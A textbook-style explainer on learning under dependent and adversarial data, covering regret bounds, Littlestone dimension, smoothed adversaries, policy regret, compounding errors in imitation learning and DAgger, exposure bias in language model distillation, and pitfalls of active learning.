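The proof follows the total weight W, which starts at N. If the best rule has total loss L*, W ends no lower than that rule's own weight, e^(−ηL*). In each round W is multiplied by the average of e^(−η × loss) under the learner's current probabilities. By Hoeffding's lemma, this factor is at most e^(−ηm + η²/8), where m is the learner's expected loss in the round. If M is the sum of these expected losses, then

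e^(−ηL*) ≤ N·e^(−ηM + η²T/8), and therefore M − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

Setting η = √(8 ln N / T) makes the right-hand side as small as possible:

M − L* ≤ √(T ln N / 2).

With 1,000 rules and 10,000 rounds, this is about 186 excess mistakes, or fewer than two in every hundred rounds. η is about 0.074, so each mistake cuts a rule's weight by about 7%. A rule that has made 100 more mistakes than another is about 1,700 times less likely to be picked.

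The guarantee is relative to the best single rule, so if the best of the thousand rules mislabels 40% of the messages, the learner may mislabel almost 42%. A system that starts on its old routes and ends up in the market is compared with one rule for the whole run, and that rule may be mediocre in both places. A regret bound still applies to data that a system's own behaviour generates, and DAgger, an algorithm for imitating an expert, uses this fact.

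### Turning a run into a single rule

Exponential weights produces one rule per round, but a company usually wants to install a single filter. *Online-to-batch conversion* picks one of the T rounds at random and installs the rule from that round.

If the messages are i.i.d., the regret bound also limits the expected risk of the installed rule. The rule hₜ depends only on messages before round t, so it is independent of message t, and its expected loss on that message, given the earlier ones, is R(hₜ). The expected risk of the installed rule therefore equals the learner's expected average loss, which is at most the expected average loss of the best rule in hindsight plus regret/T. The best rule in hindsight does at least as well on the sample as h*, the rule with the lowest true risk, so its expected average loss is at most R(h*). With 1,000 rules and 10,000 messages, the installed rule's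 expected risk is within 0.019 of R(h*).

Replacing rₜ with R(hₜ) brings back the i.i.d. assumption. If each round has its own distribution, round 37 tests h₃₇ only on that round's distribution. The robot might install a rule that it last used in a park and then drive into the market. Under feedback, installing the rule may itself create a distribution that did not occur in any round.

Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2018), in *Online Learning*, prove that when the adversary must draw i.i.d. examples, the same classes are learnable online as from a batch. The added difficulty of online learning therefore comes from letting the adversary choose examples in response to the learner, not from receiving them one at a time.

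### What a reacting source can do to a simple class

The cutoff filter is among the easiest classes to learn from i.i.d. data, because its VC dimension is 1. Let the scores be real numbers between 0 and 1. The adversary first presents a message with score 0.5 and declares the learner's prediction wrong. If the label is spam, the cutoff must lie below 0.5, and the next message has score 0.25. If the label is legitimate, the next score is 0.75. The adversary keeps halving the interval this way, and after every round some cutoff still agrees with all the labels so far. A predictable learner makes a mistake in every round. If the adversary chooses each label by tossing a coin, a randomising learner errs in half the rounds on average, or 5,000 of 10,000, while the best cutoff makes no mistakes.

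The *Littlestone dimension* measures how long a class allows this to go on. It is defined using binary trees with a message at each branching point, where the message's label decides which branch comes next. The dimension is the depth of the deepest tree in which every path, with its messages and labels, agrees with some rule in the class. The next message in a path may depend on the labels before it, whereas the VC dimension uses the same messages for every labelling. For cutoffs on a continuous scale, the Littlestone dimension is infinite. If a filter can produce only 1,023 different scores, the dimension is 10, because ten halvings leave only one possible cutoff. The adversary can therefore force mistakes on this class indefinitely only if the scores have unlimited precision.

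For a class with finite Littlestone dimension d, the best possible regret over T rounds grows as √(dT). Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* by removing a logarithmic factor from earlier upper bounds. If d is infinite, no learner can guarantee that its regret per round shrinks to zero.

Alon and colleagues mainly study a setting closer to a system that changes its own data. A navigation app, for example, samples traffic to find empty roads and then sends drivers down them, which changes the traffic it measures. In their model, an adversary supplies a stream of items and sees which ones the sampler keeps. For every event in a class, the share of items in the event should be nearly the same in the sample as in the stream. When the class consists of cutoffs, the adversary can prevent this by halving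 again. After each item the sampler keeps, the adversary presents only larger numbers, and after each item the sampler discards, only smaller ones. Every kept number then lies below every discarded one. If the sampler keeps 1% of the stream, some cutoff has the entire sample on one side and 99% of the stream on the other.

Simple random sampling still works for every class with finite Littlestone dimension d. A sample of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² gives an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, however long the stream is and however its later items depend on the earlier sampling. This bound has the same form as the i.i.d. result, with the Littlestone dimension in place of the VC dimension.

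### Sequential Rademacher complexity

The union bound handled a thousand fixed rules on dependent data, and cutoffs show that an infinite class needs more care. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities*, measure a class by how well it can match coin tosses. Let s₁ to s_T be independent fair signs, each +1 or −1, and let zₜ be an example that may depend on the signs before round t. For a class G of functions, the *sequential Rademacher complexity* is

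R_T(G) = sup over z of E[ max over g in G of (1/T) Σ sₜ·g(zₜ) ],

where "sup over z" means the worst way of letting examples depend on earlier signs.

On a list of 10,000 different scores fixed in advance, cutoffs match random signs badly. If we multiply each sign by the 0 or 1 that a cutoff assigns and average the products, the expected maximum over all cutoffs is only about 0.008. If each score may depend on earlier signs, it can be placed halfway through the range of cutoffs that still fit those signs. Some cutoff then assigns 1 wherever the sign is +1 and 0 wherever it is −1, so the expected maximum is 0.5 for any number of scores T.

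When G consists of the losses of the rules in a class, 2R_T(G) bounds the expected value of the largest amount by which any rule's average conditional risk exceeds its observed average loss. This holds however the data arise. Rakhlin and colleagues also report a matching lower bound, so uniform convergence over dependent data holds exactly when the complexity shrinks to zero. *Majorizing Measures, Sequential Complexities, and Online Learning* (Block, Dagan and Rakhlin, 2021) gives a uniform convergence bound that holds with high probability and has the same form as the classical bounds. For classification, the complexity also equals, up to a factor of 2, the smallest regret per round that any learner can guarantee. The argument shows that a learner with this guarantee exists but does not construct one.

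### Sources that cannot aim precisely

Few systems face an adversary that keeps halving intervals for 10,000 rounds. A *smoothed* adversary can still react to the whole history, but it must draw each input from a distribution instead of choosing it exactly. This distribution must give any event A a probability of at most μ(A)/σ, where μ is a fixed *base measure* and 0 < σ ≤ 1. The inputs are i.i.d. draws from μ when σ = 1, and the restriction disappears as σ approaches 0.

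A robot that chooses among ten districts fits this description if the distribution of images within each district stays fixed. Let μ be an equal mixture of the ten distributions. No event is more than ten times as likely under any plan as under μ, even if the robot spends every day in one district, so σ = 0.1 covers every plan.

The restriction makes cutoffs learnable again. Suppose μ is uniform over scores from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.01, so the adversary can confine each score to an interval of width 0.01 and move the interval at will. Exponential weights, run on cutoffs spaced a millionth apart, has regret of at most about 263 over 10,000 rounds against the best of these million cutoffs. A cutoff between two of them differs from its neighbour only on scores in the gap, and each round's score falls in a given gap with probability at most 0.000001/0.01, or one in ten thousand. With probability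 above 99.9%, no gap receives more than 11 of the 10,000 scores. The regret against the best of all cutoffs is then at most about 274 excess mistakes, whereas an unrestricted adversary could force 5,000.

*Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) extends this to every class of finite VC dimension d. The main step in the proof is to show that the T inputs of a smoothed adversary almost certainly all lie within a larger set of independent uniform draws, whose size is T/σ up to logarithmic factors. If two similar rules disagree only on a small set of inputs, not too many of the independent draws fall in that set, so not too many of the adversary's inputs can either. The resulting regret is of order √(T·d·ln(1/σ)), up to logarithmic factors and a smaller additional term, and a lower bound nearly matches it.

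Smoothness constrains the inputs but not the labels. Rakhlin and colleagues' work on constrained adversaries had found that the choice of inputs determines how hard learning is, however an opponent chooses the labels. In one of their examples, adding exponentially small noise to the inputs was enough to make a class with infinite Littlestone dimension learnable.

The cutoff calculation used μ to place the grid, but a system that changes its own data will rarely know μ. Voitovych, Block and colleagues (2026) cite the feedback loops of recommender and trading systems as a reason to drop the independence assumption. Their paper, *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning*, gives an algorithm that does not need μ, σ or T. In each round, the algorithm adds fresh random noise to the score of every past example and picks the rule with the lowest perturbed total. The noise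 prevents one new example from overturning the choice, the instability that the adversary with two rules exploited. The regret is of order d√(T/σ), up to logarithmic factors.

When μ is unknown, the guarantee is weaker because the bound contains a factor of √(1/σ) instead of √(ln(1/σ)). At σ = 0.01, these factors are 10 and about 2.1. According to Voitovych and colleagues, the dependence on σ in their bound is the best possible for an unknown μ. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) describes the results with and without knowledge of μ as essentially the same, which is fair for the growth in T but not for the dependence on σ. Liu and Roy (2026) prove in *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure* that forecasting probabilities is also harder when μ is unknown.

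### What regret leaves out

Regret compares the learner with a fixed rule on the same data. When the data respond to the learner's actions, the fixed rule would have met different data. Suppose a system chooses between actions C and D, and its losses depend on its previous action:

| Previous action | Loss of C now | Loss of D now |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.9 |

A system plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who copies its last move. In every round, defecting gives the system a loss 0.1 lower than cooperating would. A system that always defects loses 0.9 a round and has no regret, because it would have lost 1.0 by cooperating in each of those rounds. A system that always cooperates loses 0.2 a round.

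Low regret is harmful here. Apart from the first round, a system that plays C in a fraction f of rounds has an average loss of 0.9 − 0.7f and a regret of 0.1f per round. If an algorithm's regret per round shrinks to zero, as it does for exponential weights, then f must also shrink to zero, and the average loss approaches 0.9, the worst possible.

In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012), Arora, Dekel and Tewari point out that an algorithm can achieve low regret by finding an action that makes every later option bad. They propose *policy regret*, which is the algorithm's total loss minus the total loss it would have incurred by playing the best fixed action from the start. Always playing D has a policy regret of 0.7 a round, or about 7,000 over 10,000 rounds.

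No algorithm can keep policy regret low in every environment. Arora and colleagues prove this with an adversary that reacts only to the system's first action. If that action is y, the system loses 1 in every later round; otherwise it loses nothing. When there are two actions, the adversary chooses y to be the one the system is more likely to play first. The system's expected loss is then at least half the number of later rounds, while always playing the other action would lose nothing. Ordinary regret is zero, because nothing the system does after the first round can change its losses.

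If the environment reacts only to the last m actions, the system can restore a guarantee by dividing the run into blocks longer than m rounds, playing one action throughout each block and giving the learning algorithm the block's average loss. In the table, m is 1, so blocks of two rounds are enough. After a block of C, another block of C averages 0.2 and a block of D averages 0.5. After a block of D, the averages are 0.6 for C and 0.9 for D. C now has the lower average loss in both cases, so an algorithm with low regret over blocks learns to play it.

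Longer blocks reduce the influence of earlier actions but give the algorithm fewer chances to learn. When the system chooses among finitely many actions and observes only the loss of the one it takes, the best block length gives a policy regret of order T^(2/3), compared with the usual √T for regret. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, find the same rate when the system pays a cost each time it switches actions. The system can run in blocks without knowing m, but the guarantee holds only if m is finite and the blocks are longer than m.

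*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that the conflict in the table also arises elsewhere. In some environments, every sequence of actions with low ordinary regret has high policy regret, and vice versa. The paper also proves that the conflict disappears when two players repeat a game and each uses an algorithm that has low ordinary regret and is *stable*, meaning that its action probabilities change little when a few of the opponent's recent moves change. Both players then have low policy regret as well. Exponential weights is stable, but an opponent who copies the system's last move is not, because changing that one move completely changes the reply.

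## How fast do errors grow when a system acts on its own predictions?

A car can learn to steer from recordings that pair camera images with a human driver's steering actions. A supervised learner fits a policy that predicts the action from the image. This method is *behaviour cloning*, the simplest form of *imitation learning*, in which a system learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. It treats driving as a prediction problem like spam filtering, although each steering prediction affects the next image. If the car steers slightly too far to the right, its next image comes from a position near the kerb, and a human who kept to the middle of the lane never recorded such an image.

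The car is therefore trained on the states that the human visits, but has to drive in the states that it visits itself. A *state* is the situation at one step, such as the car's position, speed and surroundings. The correct action for a given state stays the same, so only the inputs shift. The guarantee for i.i.d. samples can still bound the car's error rate on the human's states, but the passengers' safety depends on its error rate on the states it visits itself.

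### From one mistake to many

Let a drive have T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let J(π) be the expected total cost of a drive under policy π. Write π* for the human's policy and ε for the probability that the cloned policy π picks a different action from the human's, averaged over the states of the human's drives. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound that grows with the square of the number of steps:

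J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

To see why, suppose the human and the car drive under identical conditions, with the same start and the same traffic. They stay in the same place as long as the car picks the human's actions. If the car has left the human's path by step t, then π disagrees with the human in at least one of the first t states of the human's drive. By the union bound, the chance of this is at most the sum of the error rates in those t states, which is never more than Tε. Once the car leaves the path, its cost can exceed the human's by as much as 1 at each step. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε per step, or T²ε over the whole drive.

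The chance that the car has left the path also bounds the total variation distance between the car's states and the human's. This shift comes from the policy's own past errors, rather than from a route planner as in the earlier delivery robot example. A policy that made no errors on the human's states would therefore cause no shift.

In the worst case, the car never recovers. Suppose it errs with probability 1% in each state on the human's path, and after its first error every later action is wrong too. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, use this case to explain the quadratic growth. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and leads to T − t + 1 errors in total. Adding up these products gives

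T − (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − ε)^T)/ε

expected errors. For 100 steps this is about 37, against 1 if errors did not affect later states.

| Steps | Expected errors, no compounding | Expected errors, no recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 901 |

Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the errors by about 70. Growth then slows because most drives have already failed. If the car can't recover from an error, its error rate on the states the human visits would have to fall from 1% to about 0.02% to get back to one expected error in 100 steps. Under Hoeffding's inequality, estimating an error rate with a tolerance fifty times smaller takes 2,500 times as many examples.

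### Letting the learner drive while the expert labels

More recordings of good driving add little if they all show the same good driving. *DAgger* (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, collects examples that these recordings lack by letting the learner make its own mistakes. In the first round, the human drives and the algorithm fits a policy to the recordings. In each later round, the current policy drives, and the human labels every state the car reached with the right action. The algorithm adds these labelled states to the earlier data and fits a new policy to all of it. After N rounds, it returns the policy that performs best in validation. The human can also keep control for a share of the steps in the early rounds, so that a poor first policy does not fill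 the dataset with useless situations.

The guarantee comes from a bound on the learner's regret. Let πᵢ be the policy that drives in round i, and let ℓᵢ(π) be the error rate of any policy π on the states that πᵢ reaches. If the learner's average regret is γ, then

(1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) ≤ min over π of (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(π) + γ.

Each term on the left is the error rate of one policy on the states it produces itself. The minimum on the right, ε_N, is the error rate of the best single policy on all the states collected. Since the smallest of N numbers is no larger than their average, at least one policy has an error rate of at most ε_N + γ on its own states.

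This argument still holds under feedback, unlike online-to-batch conversion, because round i tests πᵢ on exactly the distribution that πᵢ creates. Minimizing regret also does no harm here, unlike in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because the learner only has to match the expert's labels, and the label for a state does not depend on how the learner reached it.

Fitting each new policy to all past data means choosing the rule with the lowest past loss, and an adversary can defeat this strategy when the loss is 0 or 1. Ross and colleagues therefore assume a strongly convex loss, such as squared error with a penalty on large weights. Another round of data then moves the best fit only slightly, and the average regret after N rounds shrinks roughly as 1/N. With about T rounds, the excess error is of order 1/T per step, which adds up to a constant over a drive of T steps. This result assumes unlimited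 driving in each round. For only a few drives per round, they use the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, and the number of rounds required is of order T²·ln(1/δ).

An error rate on the policy's own states still has to be converted into a cost. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If π has error rate ε on its own states, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

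In the proof, π first controls the whole drive. The expert then takes over the last step, then the last two, and so on until it drives the whole way. Each change replaces one action in a state that π reached, with the expert driving afterward, so it changes the expected cost by at most u times the chance that π and the expert disagree at that step. Over T steps, the changes add up to at most uTε, which is 5 when ε = 1%, T = 100 and u = 5. But a 1% error rate is often harder to achieve on the learner's own states than on the expert's, because one policy has to be right both in the lane and on the verge. If no policy in the class can do both, ε_N stays large however many rounds DAgger runs.

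Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off. A human provided the correct steering, and a linear controller learned to reproduce it from images of 25 by 19 pixels. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap of data, or about 1,000 examples. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because the human's laps were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds, DAgger produced a policy that kept the kart on the track every time. With an earlier algorithm by Ross and Bagnell, which drives with a random mixture of policies, the kart still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

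In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped well before reaching them, so it gave no examples of getting free. The best version of DAgger trained a player that covered an average distance of 3,030 on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long. In that version, the planner had control half the time in the second round, and its share halved in each later round. When the learned player had full control from the second round on, the average was 2,980.

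The third test was recognizing handwriting one character at a time. A classifier that ignored the neighbouring characters got 82% right. Accuracy rose to 83.6% when the classifier also received the previous character as an input, with the correct character supplied in training, and to 85.5% with DAgger, which trained on the classifier's own previous guesses. The previous guess is a small part of each input, so errors have little opportunity to compound. All three experiments used small linear models, so they illustrate the mechanism but can't be used to estimate its size in current systems.

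### What expert queries cannot fix

Rajaraman and colleagues proved that no learner can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case. They studied worlds with a finite number of states |S| and learners given N demonstrations of T steps. For every learner, there is a world where its expected cost exceeds the expert's by at least the order of |S|T²/N. This holds even if the learner drives the N episodes itself and queries the expert in every state it visits. Behaviour cloning already achieves this order when the expert is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same situation. In the worst case, a task twice as long therefore needs about four times as many demonstrations to keep the excess cost the same, with or without queries.

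The reason is that N episodes miss some of the rare states. In such a state the learner has no data on what the expert would do or where its own actions lead, so it has to guess, and in the worst-case environment a wrong guess ruins the rest of the run. DAgger's queries do not help, because the expert can label only states that the learner has reached.

Rajaraman and colleagues also found that in the example Ross and Bagnell used to demonstrate quadratic growth in error, behaviour cloning would copy the expert perfectly after a single demonstration. The example proves that a policy with error rate ε *can* do that badly, but not that learning from data has to produce such a policy. Knowing how actions change the state improves the worst-case bound more than access to the expert does. With a deterministic expert and known dynamics, for instance from an accurate simulator, Rajaraman and colleagues'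 algorithm reduces the bound to order |S|T^(3/2)/N.

These results agree with the DAgger bound once u is taken into account. A problem is *recoverable* if u is small, so that the expert can repair any single mistake at little cost. In the worst world of Rajaraman and colleagues, u is of order T, and the bound uTε is quadratic again. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) compares three cases:

| Expert's recovery after a mistake | Behaviour cloning | DAgger |
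|---|---|---|
| In one step | Up to order T²ε | Order Tε |
| In k steps | Up to order T²ε | Order kTε |
| Impossible | Up to order T²ε | Up to order T²ε |

Behaviour cloning can do badly even in the easiest case, where the human could bring the car back into the lane in one step. The recordings never show this correction because the human never left the lane. When recovery is impossible, the loss still grows quadratically even with expert feedback. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) reaches the same conclusion and finds that an error rate of κ on a single state leads to a loss of order κT².

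Querying the expert can greatly reduce the data needed when mistakes are easy to recover from, as *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) also notes. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) compare the number of samples needed to come within a fixed margin of the expert's performance in *How to Guide Your Learner*. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this number grows as |S|T² for behaviour cloning and as u|S|T for DAgger. For u = 5 and T = 100, DAgger needs about a twentieth as many samples.

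Liu and colleagues object that recoverability often fails where mistakes are dangerous. On a mountain road, no expert can undo the step that takes the car over the edge. DAgger also lets an untrained policy control the car while the human only provides labels. This is unsafe, and the labels may be worse because the human doesn't feel the car respond. In their alternative, the expert takes over whenever the learner's action would add more than a threshold p to the loss. The extra loss is then at most pT + δεT², where δ is the share of steps that exceed the threshold and ε is the error rate on the stored corrections. With p = 0.01, δ = 2%, ε = 1% and T = 100, the bound is 3. The quadratic term remains but is small if serious mistakes are rare. The method needs a good estimate of the loss from each mistake before the learner makes it.

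Recent work also tries to predict recoverability. RECON, a method from *Beyond Conservatism* (2026), uses a learned model of the environment to simulate several steps of the current policy and estimate whether it would return to states like the expert's. It then collects data mostly near the expert's states rather than in situations that are merely unfamiliar. Its predictions correlated strongly with the recoveries observed when the policy actually ran. A version guided only by uncertainty learned well at first but did worse later. These predictions help decide where to collect data, but the correlation does not bound u.

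### Whole runs as examples

The steps of a drive depend on one another, but separate demonstrations by the same human can still be independent draws from one distribution of drives. The i.i.d. guarantee then applies with a whole drive as the example. Suppose the class contains M policies, including the human's, and the learner picks one that matches every action in all N demonstrations. A policy that would disagree with the human somewhere in more than a fraction q of drives passes this test with probability at most (1 − q)^N ≤ e^(−qN). By the union bound, the chance that any such policy passes is at most M·e^(−qN), which equals δ when

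q = ln(M/δ)/N.

For 1,000 policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, q is about 0.0099. With 95% confidence, the car leaves the human's path in at most about 1% of drives, whether a drive has 100 steps or 10,000.

This is a much stronger result than an error rate of 1% per step. Over drives of 100 steps, the same 1% average could come from one wrong action in every drive or from a hundred wrong actions in one drive out of a hundred. If the car cannot recover from a wrong action, it fails in every drive in the first case and in 1% of drives in the second.

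If a drive can cost at most R in total, the expected extra cost is at most qR. When the only cost is a crash that ends the drive, R = 1 and the bound doesn't depend on the drive's length. When each step can cost 1, R = T and the bound grows linearly with length. The growth becomes quadratic again if the class of policies also grows with the length of the drive. For example, if policies can use a different rule at every step and choose from A actions, the class contains A^(|S|T) policies. Then ln M is |S|T·ln A, and with R = T the bound is of order |S|T²·ln(A)/N, which matches the lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues except for the factor ln A.

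Foster and colleagues extended this reasoning in 2024 by analysing *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability a policy gave to the expert's action. Summed over a run, log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the whole sequence of actions, so minimising it fits entire runs. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) summarises the result as showing that the length of the task may then have no adverse effect on performance. Errors therefore need not compound, even without queries, provided that the class contains a good match for the expert and the total penalty over a run stays bounded.

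### Actions on a continuous scale

A steering angle can take any value in a range, so a learned policy almost never matches the human's angle exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues give a simple learning problem in which n examples are enough to predict every value to within about 1/n, yet the prediction is never exactly right, so its error rate is 100% if predictions are counted only as right or wrong. The argument about whole runs then gives no information, because every drive departs slightly from the human's path immediately. Whether the car stays near that path depends on whether these small deviations fade or grow.

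Errors can grow exponentially, even in a *stable* system, where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed a family of problems that are stable both when nobody intervenes and when the expert is in control. For any method that learns only from demonstrations and returns a smooth, deterministic policy, there is some problem in the family where the policy's error over T steps is at least c × 1.05^T times the error achievable on the expert's states, where c is a constant. This growth stops at a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05^T is about 131 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

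The proof uses two possible systems that cannot be distinguished using the demonstrations alone. The expert's corrections in each system keep it stable, but would amplify deviations in the other. A policy that did nothing would be safe in both, but it would not reproduce the expert's actions. A smooth policy that does reproduce them makes one of the two systems unstable, and the demonstrations don't show which system the learner is in.

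Some common techniques in robotics fall outside the theorem. With *action chunking*, the policy outputs several actions at a time without observing the state in between. A *diffusion policy* generates each action by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, so the spread of its actions can vary with the state. On a simulated version of the difficult system, errors compounded badly with ordinary behaviour cloning, a diffusion policy did better, and chunks of four or eight actions helped further. Sending no control signal gave larger errors at first but eventually smaller errors than every learned policy, because the undisturbed system settles by itself.

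Demonstrations that cover the possible states widely enough can also limit how much errors compound in plain behaviour cloning, if the expert keeps the system stable. A learner that knows the dynamics can restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable. But if the system may be unstable and its dynamics are unknown, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

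### Language models that continue their own text

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In imitation learning terms, the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. During standard training, the model predicts each token of a reference text from the correct tokens before it. In use, it continues text it wrote itself. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*.

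Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen from 2006 that shows the effect in miniature. A model predicts a sequence from its previous symbol and errs with probability ε when that symbol is correct. If it has to use its own previous output instead, the expected number of mistakes in T symbols can reach

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

For ε = 1% and T = 100, this total is about 29. It is lower than the 37 for the car that never recovers because the formula describes a case with two possible symbols, where a second error can cancel the first.

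Language models choose from a finite set of tokens and usually train on log loss, so the analysis of whole runs gives a reason to expect their errors to grow more slowly than errors in steering angles. That reason is weaker when the model cannot match its source. A common case is *distillation*, in which a small student model learns from a larger teacher. In *off-policy distillation*, the student trains on text the teacher wrote, which is behaviour cloning. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each token, much as DAgger's expert labels the learner's states.

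*Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured both approaches on long chains of reasoning. The teachers were Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Instruct after a first phase of training on the teachers' text. The student was much less confident than the teacher in the steps of the teacher's reasoning. The student's next-token probabilities after its own text also differed from those after the teacher's text, and the difference grew as the text became longer, as one would expect if errors accumulate.

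The teacher's probabilities drifted in the same way. On text the student wrote, the teacher also consistently gave the student's tokens lower probability than the student did. Wang and colleagues call this *reversed exposure bias*. The student's flawed reasoning is unfamiliar input for the teacher, so the teacher's probabilities penalize the student's tokens without indicating a good continuation. They argue that in the worst case the teacher's signal becomes noise.

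These measurements fit that account but do not establish it, because even a reliable teacher should give low probability to a wrong step and make different predictions after different texts. A more direct test would count how often the teacher reaches the right answer from the student's flawed beginnings. If the account is correct, it weakens the case for on-policy training, because DAgger's bound depends on what happens once the expert takes over. A teacher that cannot recover from a bad line of reasoning makes u large, as does a road on which recovery is impossible.

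Their method, MOTAB, tries to keep the teacher in familiar contexts. It scores each reasoning step by the geometric mean of the teacher's probabilities for its tokens. For example, a step of four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 scores about 0.44. The minimum acceptable score is lower where the teacher is uncertain, since several continuations may then be valid. When a step falls below the minimum, MOTAB looks back for the sharpest drop in score that followed an acceptable step, and the teacher continues from just before that drop. It looks back because the flaw often occurs before the step that reveals it, as when a false premise leads to a contradiction two steps later.

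MOTAB's training text keeps the student's wrong steps and adds a transition and the teacher's correction, so the student sees examples of recovery. An earlier approach, speculative distillation, replaces each bad token as soon as it appears. Wang and colleagues object that this removes the errors the student needs to learn from, and that the teacher still has to continue from disjointed text. With three student models and questions from two datasets, MOTAB improved average performance on reasoning tasks by roughly 3%. This supports training on the student's own errors with corrections from a teacher that starts from sound text, but the gain does not measure how much of the students' remaining error comes from exposure bias.

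## What goes wrong when a system chooses which labels it sees?

The expert in DAgger labels whatever states the learner reaches, but many systems control more directly which labels they see. A bank sees repayment only on the loans it grants, and a company with ten million stored messages pays someone to label a few thousand of them. Even if the applicants or messages are i.i.d., the labelled ones may not be, because earlier labels can influence which label the system gets next.

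### A region the learner never checks

In *active learning*, the learner sees many unlabelled inputs and chooses which ones to send to a person for labelling. A common strategy is to fit a rule to the labels so far and then ask about the input closest to the rule's boundary, where the rule is least certain. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* (2009) shows how this can fail, using four groups of points on a line. In a version for the cutoff filter, the mail looks like this:

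| Spam score | Share of mail | True label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.20 | 45% | Legitimate |
| 0.25 to 0.30 | 5% | Spam |
| 0.475 to 0.525 | 5% | Legitimate below 0.5, spam above |
| 0.80 to 1 | 45% | Spam |

The best cutoff lies between 0.20 and 0.25. It mislabels only the legitimate messages just below 0.5, which make up 2.5% of the mail.

Suppose the learner starts with ten random messages. With probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, all ten come from the two large groups. In that case, the learner first places its cutoff halfway between the highest legitimate score and the lowest spam score, which is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. It then moves the cutoff only when it misclassifies a newly labelled message, and only just far enough to correct that error. The unlabelled messages nearest to the cutoff are those in the group around 0.5, so it requests a label for one of them. Any correction moves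 the cutoff closer to 0.5 but not past it, so the next request is also for a message in this group. New mail keeps the group from running out, so the learner never requests a label for a message scoring between 0.25 and 0.30. It settles on a cutoff of 0.5, misses all the spam in that range, and has an error rate of 5% however many labels it requests.

The learner's training data contain no sign of the problem. A cutoff of 0.5 correctly classifies every labelled message, so its empirical risk is zero. If the learner had picked messages at random, one in twenty would have come from the neglected group, and the learner would have ended up near the best cutoff.

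### What chosen labels can save

Taking this risk can greatly reduce the number of labels a learner needs. Suppose a spam filter gives each message a score, and some cutoff separates spam from other mail perfectly. With random labels, a learner needs roughly a million to reach an error rate of one in a million. An active learner can instead sort a million unlabelled messages by score and request the label of the middle one. If it is spam, the cutoff lies below it, and otherwise above. Each label halves the remaining range, so about 20 are enough.

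Some methods keep much of this saving without neglecting a region. CAL, named after Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, keeps every rule that agrees with all the labels so far and requests a message's label only if two of these rules disagree on it. After ten labels from the two large groups, every cutoff between those groups is still possible, so CAL would request the label of the first message that scores 0.27. CAL assumes that some rule makes no mistakes, which is false in the four-group example. A later method, DHM, keeps every rule whose error is within a margin of the lowest, and a generalisation bound sets that margin. When the remaining rules agree on a message, DHM adds it to the training set with the label they agree on. That label may be wrong, but it changes every remaining rule's error count by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

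How many fewer labels CAL needs depends on how quickly disagreement shrinks as the remaining rules get closer to the best one. Consider the rules that each differ from the best rule on at most a share r of inputs. The *disagreement coefficient* θ is the smallest number such that, for every r, the inputs on which at least one of these rules differs from the best rule make up at most a share θr of all inputs. For cutoffs, θ is at most 2, because these rules can differ from the best one only within a band of probability r on either side of it. When some rule is perfect, CAL needs on the order of θd·log(1/ε) labels to reach error ε, up to smaller logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension. Labelling randomly chosen inputs takes on the order of d/ε labels.

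Noise limits how much choosing labels helps. If the best rule in the class has error rate ν, any active learner needs at least order dν²/ε² labels in the worst case to come within ε of that rate, while a learner given random labels needs order dν/ε². So if the best filter errs on 10% of messages and the tolerance is much smaller than that, choosing labels reduces the number needed by a factor of about ten rather than fifty thousand.

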